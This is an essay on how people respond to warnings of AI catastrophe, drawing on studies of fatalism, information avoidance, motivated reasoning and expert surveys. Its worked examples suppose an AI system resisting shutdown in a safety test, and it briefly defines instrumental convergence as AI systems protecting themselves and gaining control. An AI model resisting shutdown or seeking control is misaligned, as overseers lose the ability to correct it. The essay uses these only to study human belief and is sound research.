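Researchers have studied this question for climate change but not for AI. Two sets of cross-national surveys, with more than 50,000 respondents in 48 countries, measured how dangerous people thought climate change was and whether they thought it was unstoppable. People who saw a danger were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay for action. People who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to do either, and this belief also affected how far a sense of danger led to action. The campaigners' argument predicts this pattern. But these findings concern behaviour and willingness to pay, and a person who refuses to pay may still favour a law.

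Another climate study, described in Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024), distinguished two kinds of doubt that matter for AI. Constructive doubt includes the thought that "most people are unwilling to take individual action", while fatalistic doubt includes the thought that humans cannot affect the climate "because you can't fight Mother Nature". The researchers asked people how likely they were to contact officials or sign petitions, and whether they supported policies such as limits on carbon emissions. Constructive doubt went with more support and more willingness to act, as the rival account predicts, while fatalistic doubt went with less of both, as the campaigners fear.

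The fatalistic item has a flaw that would make the campaigners' argument look stronger than it is. Someone who thinks climate change is natural would agree that people can't fight Mother Nature, and would oppose limits on emissions because he thinks emissions do no harm. His answers would look like fatalism lowering support, although his disbelief that people cause climate change explains both answers. A cleaner item is "it's already too late to do anything about global warming", because people have to accept that there is a problem to think it is too late to solve. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2023) reports that 14 percent of Americans agreed with that statement in December 2022. Pollsters could include the same statement about AI catastrophe in a survey with questions on regulation.

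### How fear can hide the effect

Even with such a question, a simple comparison could mislead. Fear probably makes people want regulation. It may also go with fatalism, as fear of breast cancer went with fatalism about it among the American women. If so, many fatalists would be frightened and support regulation for that reason, and fatalism could seem to raise support while actually lowering it. The invented figures below, for 2,000 people, show how.

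| | People | Support regulation | Number of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little fear, not fatalist | 900 | 40% | 360 |
| Little fear, fatalist | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Great fear, not fatalist | 500 | 80% | 400 |
| Great fear, fatalist | 500 | 70% | 350 |
| **All who are not fatalists** | **1,400** | **54%** | **760** |
| **All fatalists** | **600** | **63%** | **380** |

Fatalists are 10 points less supportive of regulation than other people, both among those with little fear and among the very frightened. Yet fatalists overall are 9 points more supportive, because very frightened people are more supportive and five in six fatalists are very frightened, compared with just over a third of everyone else. A pollster who had not asked about fear would conclude that fatalism does not lower support for regulation and may even raise it.

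Comparing only people who are equally afraid corrects the mistake in this example but can create another. Thinking that nobody can prevent a catastrophe may itself be frightening. If so, fatalism causes some of the fear in the table, and comparing equally fearful people would hide the effect that fatalism has on support through fear. Dislike of regulation can also lead people to tell pollsters that it wouldn't work, as may have happened in Roniger's experiment. Randomly giving people the same warning with or without a credible remedy would avoid both problems.

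### Saying yes and doing something

Almost everything above concerns how people answer questions. Elected officials also respond to calls, votes and donations, which take more effort than answering a question, and fatalism is most likely to matter there. Climate researchers suspect that people's own actions depend more on a sense of personal power, while their support for policies depends more on confidence that society can solve the problem. Someone may therefore not call a legislator because they feel personally powerless, even if they aren't a fatalist.

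Battiston and colleagues, unusually, measured action as well as opinion. They offered everyone a choice of three petitions on Change.org, one for each of the statements, and linked to the chosen petition on the last screen. Almost 43 percent said they intended to sign, and around 3 percent of the sample did, about one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Fatalism need not explain much of this drop, because signing meant leaving the survey for another website and putting one's name to a public document, and many people probably agreed to sign without much thought.

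The pessimistic statement did not change people's willingness to sign, while the optimistic and balanced ones each reduced it by 3 to 3.5 points. Among participants over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 points, but the researchers tested many subgroups, so this could be chance. All of these figures are for intentions. The researchers could not link signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether a pessimistic statement changes how many people actually sign.

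Fatalism could reduce activism much more than it reduces support for regulation in polls, because the people most likely to become fatalists may also be those most likely to campaign. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 200 are very worried about AI catastrophe. Ten percent of the worried would sign a petition, as would 10 of the other 800 people, giving 30 signatures. If 100 of the worried became fatalists and none of them signed, the petition would lose 10 signatures. If those fatalists' support for regulation also fell from 80 to 70 percent, support among all 1,000 adults would fall by one percentage point, which an ordinary poll could not distinguish from chance.

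## Do people avoid information about AI catastrophe?

Some people probably avoid information about AI catastrophe, but nobody knows how many. The usual evidence is that few people search the internet for AI extinction, but lack of interest would explain that just as well. Avoidance matters because people who stop listening to warnings also miss proposals for reducing the danger. For example, Daniel muted the word "AI" on his phone after reading the 2023 statement, so he would also miss news of a workable treaty.

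### Avoiding and merely not looking

People rarely fail to learn something because they are avoiding it. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) counts a failure to learn as avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and either has free access to it or would decline it even if it were free. Daniel's neighbour skips articles about AI to save time, because they bore him, but he would sit through a conversation on the subject, so he isn't avoiding information in this sense. Daniel is, because he leaves the room when the subject comes up.

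The clearest evidence that people avoid information comes from those who give up money to stay ignorant. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, which Golman and colleagues describe, participants could learn whether they carried either of two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 rather than get the result for the first virus, and 16 percent did so for the second, which most of them thought more serious.

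Outside the laboratory, fear often explains only a small part of what looks like avoidance. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18 percent of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Of these, 23 percent said they were afraid of it, which is about 4 percent of everyone tested. Attributing every uncollected result to fear would have overstated the number of people who stayed away for that reason more than fourfold.

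### Ostriches and meerkats

The best data on avoidance come from finance, because computers record when investors look at their accounts. The term "ostrich effect" dates from Galai and Sade's 2006 paper *The "ostrich effect" and the relationship between the liquidity and the yields*, which found that Israeli government bills paid more than equally risky bank deposits. This was puzzling because investors could sell the bills at any time but not the deposits, and they normally accept a lower return for that freedom. The gap widened in uncertain periods. Galai and Sade suggested that investors disliked the steady market news that came with the bills and would accept a lower return to avoid it.

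Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi's *The ostrich effect* (2009) gave the term its present meaning of looking less often when one expects bad news. The researchers counted daily logins to Swedish state pension accounts from 2002 to 2004 and to accounts at Vanguard, an American investment company, from 2006 to 2008. When the stock market was one percent higher relative to its average over the previous four days, logins rose by 5 to 6 percent at Vanguard. They rose by just over 1 percent in Sweden, where the researchers could subtract logins made to trade.

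The pattern could have causes other than dread. Newspapers might write more about rising markets, or people might log in mainly to buy. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) tested both explanations with data from 100,000 Vanguard retirement accounts in 2007 and 2008. Logins fell by 9.5 percent after a day on which the market dropped. Each extra front-page story about the market raised logins by about 4 percent, but the ostrich effect remained after adjusting for news coverage. People also logged in far more often than they traded, so most logins were not to buy. Investors who held only bonds, and so had nothing to fear from a falling stock market, logged in more when it fell, which is hard to explain unless feelings are involved.

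Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014), in *The Meerkat Effect*, found instead that 617 British investors logged in more after the market rose and also after it fell, even at weekends, when they could not trade. They compared the investors to meerkats, which keep watch for danger. The group was unusual, since 93 percent were men and they logged in on 37 percent of trading days. But Sicherman and colleagues also found that logins rose after the most extreme falls, mostly during the financial crisis of late 2008. They concluded that people avoid ordinary bad news but pay close attention to a disaster. If so, years of occasional warnings about AI might lead people to stop paying attention, while a sudden alarming event might make them start again.

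People can avoid a subject even when they already know the bad news. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Utility*, asked investors to name their largest shareholding, then emailed them its results for the past six months and an invitation to take a paid survey about that share. People whose share had risen were 20.8 percent more likely to take the survey than people whose share had fallen, although both groups already knew the result. In a further experiment, offering new information about the share made little difference. Investors whose share had fallen avoided thinking about the loss. Someone who already believes that AI will cause a catastrophe could avoid the subject in the same way.

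People who avoid one kind of bad news can end up neglecting other things too. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that customers of a British stockbroker who had recently bought a losing share also traded less in their other shares, because they had stopped logging in. With his phone muted, Daniel misses news about extinction risk, but also news about AI scams, which he could do something about.

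### When does it pay not to know?

Several economists have proposed models in which people care about how they feel while waiting for an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. In its simplest form, the idea is that a person looks at possible bad news when

value of acting on the news > dread it brings.

The benefit of information and the dread of waiting for it can both be measured in days of life. Suppose a woman finds a lump and thinks there is a 2 percent chance that it is a cancer that early treatment would cure, giving her ten more years. Seeing a doctor is worth 0.02 × 3,650 = 73 days to her. If waiting for the result would feel as bad as losing ten days, she should go. If the cancer had no treatment, seeing the doctor would be worth nothing, and even one day of dread would be reason enough to stay home.

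For a danger that one person can hardly affect, the value of acting is

fall in the risk that one's own action brings about × what one would lose.

Daniel expects to live another 40 years and his two children another 70 each, which comes to 180 years, or 65,700 days. The table shows what reading about AI catastrophe is worth to him if it would lead him to campaign, ignoring the effort of campaigning.

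| How much Daniel's campaigning would lower the risk | Value to him of reading |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 66 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.6 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6 seconds |

If an article would spoil a reader's evening, and he considers that as bad as losing three hours, reading it is worthwhile only if he could lower the risk by more than about 1 in 526,000. This threshold doesn't depend on how likely he thinks catastrophe is. If he has almost no influence over the risk, reading has almost no value, and even slight dread makes avoiding the article worthwhile. A more convincing warning may increase his dread without increasing the value of acting, so it could make him less willing to read the next one.

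The calculation changes if Daniel cares about strangers. Eight billion people with an average of 40 years left stand to lose 320 billion years of life. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is worth an expected 320 years. If he gives a stranger's life a thousandth of the weight he gives his own, reading is still worth about four months of his own life. Avoidance therefore makes sense mainly for people who care only about themselves and their families, or who think their influence is exactly zero. A fatalist thinks everyone's influence is zero, so concern for strangers gives him no reason to read.

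People also read for reasons the model omits. Golman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants paid for information that could not have changed their decision, apparently out of curiosity. They also point out that people often find it less stressful to know the worst than to suspect it. This may be a stronger reason for a patient to get tested than for Daniel to read an article, because a test gives an answer and no article can tell him whether the catastrophe will happen. He would finish it just as uncertain and with more to worry about.

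The simplest models also don't explain why people avoid information more when they expect it to be worse. One study found that women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing. Acting on a diagnosis was at least as valuable for the women who were getting worse, so their dread must have grown faster than the value of acting.

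### Worry, fatalism and cancer information

If the model is roughly right, worried people avoid information mainly when they think it is of little use. Zhang and Jiang (2024) tested this in *Examining the Role of Information Behavior in Linking Cancer Risk Perception*, using 2,358 Chinese adults' answers to a 2017 survey. Respondents rated their worry about cancer, the usefulness of online information about it, and their agreement with the statement "I avoid being exposed to cancer information."

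More worried people looked up more health information online, but only if they thought online cancer information was useful. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale went with 0.16 points more avoidance among people who thought the information was of little use, and 0.06 points more among those who found it useful, a difference from zero that could be due to chance. Thinking the information useless did not by itself go with avoidance, so people were not simply ignoring poor websites. Dread fits these results better, but the effects are small. The correlation between worry and avoidance was 0.11, so worry accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in avoidance.

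Fatalism had a closer link with avoidance (a correlation of 0.27). Zhang and Jiang treat avoidance as the cause, since people who avoid cancer information never learn that many cancers are preventable. *Media Exposure, Cancer Beliefs, and Cancer-Related Information-Seeking or Avoidance Behavior Patterns* (He and Li, 2021) used the same survey but treated fatalism as the cause. Both teams used a statistical method that estimates the strength of a proposed link but cannot show its direction when people answer all the questions on one occasion. Fatalism and avoidance may also influence each other. The direction matters to campaigners because if avoidance produces fatalism about AI, getting people to read one hopeful article might help, but if fatalism produces avoidance, fatalists would see no use in reading and never open it.

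He and Li also found that more fatalistic people were more inclined both to seek information about cancer and to avoid it. But Leung, Chow and Wong (2017), who surveyed 224 people over 60 in Hong Kong for *Cancer-Related Information Seeking and Scanning Behaviors among Older Chinese Adults*, found that more fatalistic people were less likely to have looked for information on cancer prevention. They were about as likely as others to have come across it by chance, which suggests that they lacked the motivation to search but were not shutting it out. More fearful people had, if anything, looked more, though the difference could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for age, education and other factors.

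### Avoiding the news

Many people avoid news in general, and their reasons suggest how they might treat news about AI. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, which covered 48 countries and territories, 40 percent of people said that they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. Among those who did, 39 percent said that the news worsened their mood, and 31 percent said that the amount of it wore them out. The first reason resembles dread and the second is fatigue, and a person could easily turn off a programme about AI for either reason. These reasons are self-reported, and some people may blame the effect on their mood rather than admit that they find the news dull.

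No comparable survey seems to have asked whether people avoid news of AI catastrophe. General news avoidance would reduce the audience for AI warnings even if nobody had strong feelings about AI, because most people get those warnings through the news.

### What the search figures can show

Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test ranked existential risk last, also offer search data as evidence that extinction warnings fail to engage people. In their Google Trends data, worldwide searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from August 2021 to September 2025, though they grew unevenly. Searches peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement on extinction came out. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had little effect on them.

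Low interest would produce the same chart as avoidance. Some people may never have heard the warning, and search figures don't show how many heard it and turned away. Google Trends also reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, not as numbers of people, so a line near the bottom may still represent a large audience. Someone curious about the danger may have searched for a different phrase, such as "will AI kill us", or asked a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and react to sudden news.

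The chart is some evidence against widespread avoidance, because the most prominent warning of the period made more people look up the subject, at least briefly. Some others may have turned away at the same time without affecting the figures.

Searches for "AI suicide" surged after news reports of people who had killed themselves after using chatbots, most strongly in August 2025, when the reports concerned a 16-year-old in California. People sought out this information even though the subject is frightening and involves death. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the surge to how easily a parent can imagine such a loss. Under the dread model, another reason may be that a parent can take a child's phone away immediately but can do almost nothing right away about extinction. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time.

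Roniger's readers were slightly more inclined to look for information after the fear article, which is the most direct evidence that a frightening text need not put people off. But they only stated an intention, and few people in the petition experiment acted on theirs. To find out whether readers follow through, a researcher would need to record what they looked at over the following week.

### Avoidance, indifference or fatigue?

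Offering people the same pay to read either of two articles would not distinguish Daniel from his bored neighbour, because both would turn down the one about AI extinction. Someone who had already read twenty warnings might do the same. Researchers could tell the three apart by measuring worry and past reading beforehand, then varying the pay and the article on offer.

| What researchers would observe | Avoidance | Indifference | Fatigue with repetition |
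|---|---|---|---|
| Who refuses the article | Worried people who think nothing can be done | People who are not worried | People who have read many warnings |
| Extra pay they want for reading it | A lot | A little, for their time | A little, for their time |
| If the article promises a credible remedy | Many more agree to read | Hardly any change | More agree if the remedy is new to them |
| If it promises new and more alarming evidence | Fewer agree | More agree if they had thought the danger unreal | More agree |

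The most informative comparison is between the last two rows. Indifferent and tired readers should respond to alarming new evidence at least as well as to a remedy, while people avoiding the subject should respond only to the remedy. Researchers could also test fatigue directly by sending a random half of the participants several warnings in the month before offering them the article. If that half turns down the article more often than the other half, even though they are no more worried, repetition is the likely cause.

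Avoidance may also be a habit. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors who checked their accounts less after market falls in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008. If people who put off opening medical results or bank statements are also the ones who refuse to read articles on AI extinction, boredom with AI is an unlikely explanation. Social media companies could help by reporting how many users mute words such as "extinction" or "doom". Muting "AI" is weaker evidence of avoidance, because many people are tired of advertisements for it.

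## When is disbelief in AI catastrophe a defence, and when a judgement?

Someone can read a warning of AI catastrophe to the end and still shut it out by refusing to believe it. Sunil may be doing this when he calls the warnings marketing, though the computer scientist who agrees with him may not be. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people's wishes influence how they treat evidence, usually without their noticing. Researchers have found it in many experiments on health and politics, but apparently none have looked for it in reactions to warnings of AI catastrophe, so nobody knows how much of the disbelief comes from motivated reasoning.

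### Judging unwelcome evidence

In 1992 Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken gave coffee drinkers and non-drinkers reports on whether caffeine causes fibrocystic disease, a condition of the breast. They matched the two groups on how far they already believed in the link. After reading, the coffee drinkers believed in the link less than the non-drinkers did. The coffee drinkers had read the threatening parts but judged them more harshly. *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing* describes the same pattern for caffeine and for olestra, a fat substitute, and reports that getting people to think again about the consequences made them less defensive.

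Harsh scrutiny can be good reasoning. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a former researcher on cognitive biases, describes a 2002 experiment in which people had to test a rule by choosing which cards to turn over. Normally about 15 percent looked for the evidence that could disprove the rule, but about 50 percent did when the rule implied that they might die early. The bias lay in how easily people accepted a rule that didn't threaten them. By the same logic, Sunil's mistake may be his readiness to believe that AI will cure cancer, rather than his doubt about AI catastrophe.

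A warning can also threaten someone's beliefs about the world. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire climate warnings upset people who think the world is fair, and that these people protect their belief by doubting the warming. The Association for Psychological Science describes their two experiments in *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Feinberg and Willer first asked 97 students how far they agreed with statements such as "justice always prevails over injustice", then gave them an article on global warming that ended either in apocalypse or in possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical after the apocalyptic ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one.

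In the other experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences saying that justice prevails, and the rest got sentences saying that it often doesn't. Everyone then watched two alarming videos about children and climate change. Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that those who had read that justice prevails were 29 percent more sceptical than the others and 21 percent less willing to reduce their carbon footprints.

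These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. With 22 or 23 people in each half, researchers have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeds about 0.8 standard deviations, nearly three times the average effect of a frightening message. The second experiment also can't show that the alarming videos caused the doubt, because nobody watched a calmer one. Ten years later, Feinberg and Willer joined two colleagues in planning replications with 6,860 people. Their plan, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), describes the original studies as underpowered.

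Some later work on climate messages has been discouraging. Other researchers had reported that people attached to the existing order resist environmental action less if they hear that it is patriotic. A different team repeated that work and reported *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*. Willer also helped test the ten most-cited ways of talking about climate change against one another. Several changed attitudes, but Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that the most influential moved beliefs by only a few percentage points.

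People may also reject a problem because they dislike the remedy. Campbell and Kay's *Solution Aversion* (2014) reports four studies of this. In one, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read a proposed solution. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), 22 percent of Republicans accepted a rise of at least that size when the solution was a carbon tax or other regulation, and 55 percent did when it was free-market innovation. Democrats' answers did not depend on the solution. In a study of crime, however, people who favoured gun control played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

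The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants. If, say, 30 Republicans had read each version, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. Random assignment is still valuable, because surveys can't show which attitude influences the other. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that people who doubted climate change tended to oppose climate policies, but pointed out that either attitude could cause the other.

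### Harsh judgement without a motive

A person can rate unwelcome evidence poorly without wanting to reject it. Suppose two people read that an AI system resisted being switched off in a safety test. Both think that 80 percent of such tests are sound. They also agree that a sound test gives an alarming result 90 percent of the time if advanced AI is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it isn't, while an unsound test gives an alarming result half the time in either case. They differ only in their estimates, before reading, of the chance that advanced AI is dangerous, which were 50 percent and 2 percent.

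For the worried reader, the chance that this alarming test was sound is

0.8 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) / [0.8 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) + 0.2 × 0.5] = 80 percent.

For the sceptic it is

0.8 × (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) / [0.8 × (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) + 0.2 × 0.5] ≈ 48 percent.

The sceptic has good reason to suspect the test, because a result that contradicts his beliefs is more likely to come from a bad test. He still takes the result into account, raising his estimate of the danger from 2 to about 8.5 percent. The worried reader's estimate rises from 50 to 82 percent, and each may think the other is being stubborn.

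The essay on motivated reasoning cites a 2025 proof that if researchers know people's party but not their starting beliefs, answers that look biased could always have come from someone with different starting beliefs and no bias. Campbell and Kay's result has a similar weakness, because a Republican may reason that a scientist who recommends a carbon tax is a political opponent and so a less trustworthy source on temperatures.

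Liberman and Chaiken reduced this problem by matching people on their beliefs. In a 2024 study described in the essay, Celniker and Ditto measured beliefs and preferences separately and still found that preferences affected how people rated research. According to the essay, the difference is typically 8 to 16 percent of the rating, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. *Who is at risk of bias?* also found that people trusted science more when it suited their attitudes, but general mistrust and dislike of ambiguity did not predict who did this most. Researchers therefore can't identify motivated sceptics by these traits.

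### Is dismissal of AI doom motivated?

Nearly everyone would like AI catastrophe to be impossible, and many people also dislike the proposed remedies. A ban on advanced AI would end some people's careers and offend others who distrust government. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x risks from agi* imagines Alan, a manager at a technology company, whose salary will buy his wife's dream house and pay for his daughter's university. Thoughts of extinction threaten all this, so he persuades himself that AI will make the world better for everyone. The essay grants that there are also rational arguments against the risk.

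Wishes influence beliefs more when facts can't correct those beliefs. According to the essay on motivated reasoning, expert intuition becomes reliable only with practice and quick, clear feedback, as in chess or firefighting, and forecasts about advanced AI get almost no such feedback. People also tend to choose agreeable reading. A meta-analysis cited in the essay found odds of 1.92 to 1 in its favour, so someone choosing between two articles would pick the agreeable one about 66 percent of the time. Small biases in what a person reads, believes and remembers could add up to a large one.

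This shows that people could easily be deceiving themselves about AI, but it doesn't show that they are. The little direct evidence suggests they are not. In Roniger's experiment, the frightening article raised estimates of extinction risk more than the hopeful one did, even though readers found it less credible. If readers had been protecting a belief in a just world, the frightening article should have had the opposite effect. However, Roniger did not measure that belief and could have missed a minority who hold it strongly.

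Many sceptics also have coherent arguments. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast had said about AI. They compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction and found contradictory conclusions in 82 percent. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about present facts.

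LeCun, for example, expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and argues that extinction leaves no second chance. The two agree on what AI can do now, and they agree that extinction would be unacceptable. A person could hold either position without wishing it to be true. However, Koçak and colleagues warn that the reasons people give may not be the ones that convinced them.

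### The critics' reasons

In September 2026 an AI researcher's resignation brought the extinction warning to a mass audience, and several critics published their objections then or soon afterwards. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and that journalists assume the people who make the technology know best. This is a good reason to want evidence from outside the industry, but a weaker reason to think the danger unreal, because some of the warnings already come from outside it. Ball himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned of the danger in a 2014 book, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

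In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Nathan Hamiel (2026) objects that the warnings depend on technology that doesn't exist and that nobody explains how the killing would happen, and he wants people who predict extinction to describe a scenario in detail. He cites researchers at RAND, a policy institute, who could not show in any of their scenarios that AI could definitely threaten humanity with extinction, though they could not rule it out. Believers often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves. But the beginner can be sure because the champion has a record of beating beginners, and no superintelligence has any record to judge by. If an AI began designing its own successors without human help, Hamiel would have to give up part of his objection, and any sceptic with real reasons should do the same.

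In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that if AI companies believe their own warnings that their products may destroy humanity, they should stop making them at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe the warnings, they are frightening millions of people for money. The companies could reply that stopping alone would only leave the work to less careful rivals, an excuse that Newport compares to Ford blaming other carmakers for trucks that burst into flames. One of his readers pointed out that oil companies in the 1970s knew the risks of their product and kept selling it, so a company's behaviour is a poor guide to its beliefs. Newport's argument also concerns the companies' honesty, and a warning can be true even if the company issuing it is cynical.

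Calling these three writers deniers would not answer their arguments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes a more useful approach by setting out objections from the popular press and evaluating each on its merits.

Hamiel makes the same mistake in reverse when he explains belief in catastrophe by the believers' motives. He says that films make extinction by robots seem likely, that believers live in bubbles and seek attention, and that AI companies like to sound powerful to investors. Some of this is surely true of some people. But a company could just as well play the danger down to avoid regulation, so its interests don't show which story is false. The essay on motivated reasoning adds that people who worry about AI may be attached to their theories, to their friends or to an image of themselves as brave enough to face doom. The opposite of solution aversion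 is also possible, because someone who has long wanted to curb technology companies may welcome a danger that would justify doing so.

### Tests that work on both sides

Researchers can look for motives without deciding who is right about AI. They would vary something that has no bearing on the danger and see whether people's beliefs change.

Researchers could vary how much people have at stake. In the caffeine experiment, people who didn't drink coffee provided a comparison, but extinction would affect everyone, so researchers would have to compare people whose jobs or savings depend on AI with people who have the same p(doom) but no such stake. They could ask both groups to rate the method of a safety test before and after learning its result. If the people with AI jobs lower their ratings more when the result is alarming, their stake is probably influencing them. A campaigner whose career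 depends on the danger would show the same bias by lowering their rating when the AI behaved well.

The remedy proposed for a danger is not evidence of how likely the danger is. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the same warning with different proposals, such as a government ban or compulsory insurance against AI accidents. They would then ask how likely catastrophe is if nobody does anything, because otherwise a low answer could mean that people trust the remedy. If sceptics gave higher estimates after reading about a remedy they liked than after reading about a ban, their disbelief was partly a rejection of the ban. Testing believers would require a proposal that many of them would hate, such as letting a single company build superintelligence under government protection. If that proposal lowered their estimates, they had believed in the danger partly because they favoured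 a different remedy.

The third method is self-affirmation, in which people reflect on a value they hold, for instance by writing a few sentences about why friendship matters to them. The theory is that people who feel secure about themselves find it easier to admit a threat. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) found that coffee drinkers who did this exercise before reading a warning about caffeine accepted the warning more readily than those who did not. *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* (2009) used a similar design with 84 people to test whether the exercise also affects responses that people don't consciously control.

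Writing about friendship, as a self-affirmation exercise, gives people no information about AI. If it raises sceptics' p(doom), their disbelief was partly a defence, and if it lowers believers' p(doom), their belief was meeting some need. Researchers should include a deliberately bad argument for AI catastrophe, in case the exercise merely makes people agreeable. They would also need large samples. Tracy Epton and colleagues pooled experiments on health messages in 2015 and found that self-affirmation increased acceptance by an average of only 0.17 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 540 people in each group.

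None of these tests can diagnose an individual. But suppose researchers could replay one morning as many times as they liked for Sunil and for Helen, the computer scientist, who owns shares in an AI company.

| | Sunil | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| p(doom) after the warning alone | 1% | 2% |
| Rating of a safety test before its result | 7 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Rating after learning that the AI resisted shutdown | 3 | 6 |
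| Rating after learning that the AI obeyed | 9 | 7 |
| p(doom) if the warning proposes a government ban | 1% | 2% |
| p(doom) if it proposes compulsory insurance | 10% | 2% |
| p(doom) if they write about friendship first | 6% | 2% |

Helen's disbelief looks like a judgement, even though her shares give her a motive for it. Her p(doom) is the same whatever the remedy and whether or not she has written about friendship, and she marks the alarming test down by no more than her low starting estimate would justify. A low starting estimate could also justify part of Sunil's drop from 7 to 3. But his p(doom) is higher when the remedy is insurance or when he has written about friendship. Neither makes an AI more dangerous, so these answers show that he was rejecting a remedy and protecting himself.

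Sunil could still be right that the warnings are marketing, because people sometimes reach true conclusions for bad reasons. Helen could be unbiased and wrong, for instance if she has never come across the best argument for the step she rejects.

### Not knowing the argument

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) offers evidence that many experts are in that position. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, probably in 2024. The survey asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to protect themselves and gain control, since that helps with almost any goal. Only 21 percent said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

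Experts who knew ideas from AI safety research tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent thought that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

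The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who made up 9 percent of the sample. They know the vocabulary from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried. Disbelief could also cause the unfamiliarity, since experts who think the risk is fanciful have little reason to read about it.

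Field also measured participants' views before and after they read one of four short texts. Three concerned the dangers of powerful technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely moved, and by about the same amount for each text. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of disbelief, the warnings should have changed opinions more than the news article did. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Field suggests that participants may have been defensive. Some gave a different reason, complaining that their text simply extended a trend line into the future.

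Surveys like this one may also miss sceptics with well-informed objections. About a tenth of the 1,090 people invited to this one answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in another survey of AI researchers after reading its questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them assumed a doomer's perspective. If people like Dietterich tend to refuse, the sceptics who do answer will seem less informed than sceptics as a whole.

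Of Field's experts, 43 percent thought catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample must have held both views. Expert sceptics and worried experts may therefore differ less than their slogans suggest. To test Field's explanation, researchers could give a random half of a larger group of experts a day's course on the main arguments, taught by both believers and critics. Those who had not known the arguments should then change their minds, in one direction or the other, without also being offered a welcome remedy or asked to write an essay about friendship.

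## What do jokes and memes about AI doom do to concern?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether jokes about AI doom make people more or less concerned. In the closest experiments, funny messages about politics and climate change had small and inconsistent effects. The effect probably depends on the joke. Joanna's post that a catastrophe would at least spare her the tax return gave her friends nothing to think about. Other jokes about AI contain an argument, and people who worry about AI wrote some of the best known of these.

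### Where the jokes came from

One of the oldest of these jokes comes from a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*, in which a newsreader wrongly concludes that giant ants are about to conquer Earth and says on air that he welcomes "our new insect overlords". In February 2011 the quiz champion Ken Jennings, who was losing to IBM's computer Watson on the American show *Jeopardy!*, wrote a version about computer overlords under his last answer. People have continued to repeat the joke about robots since then.

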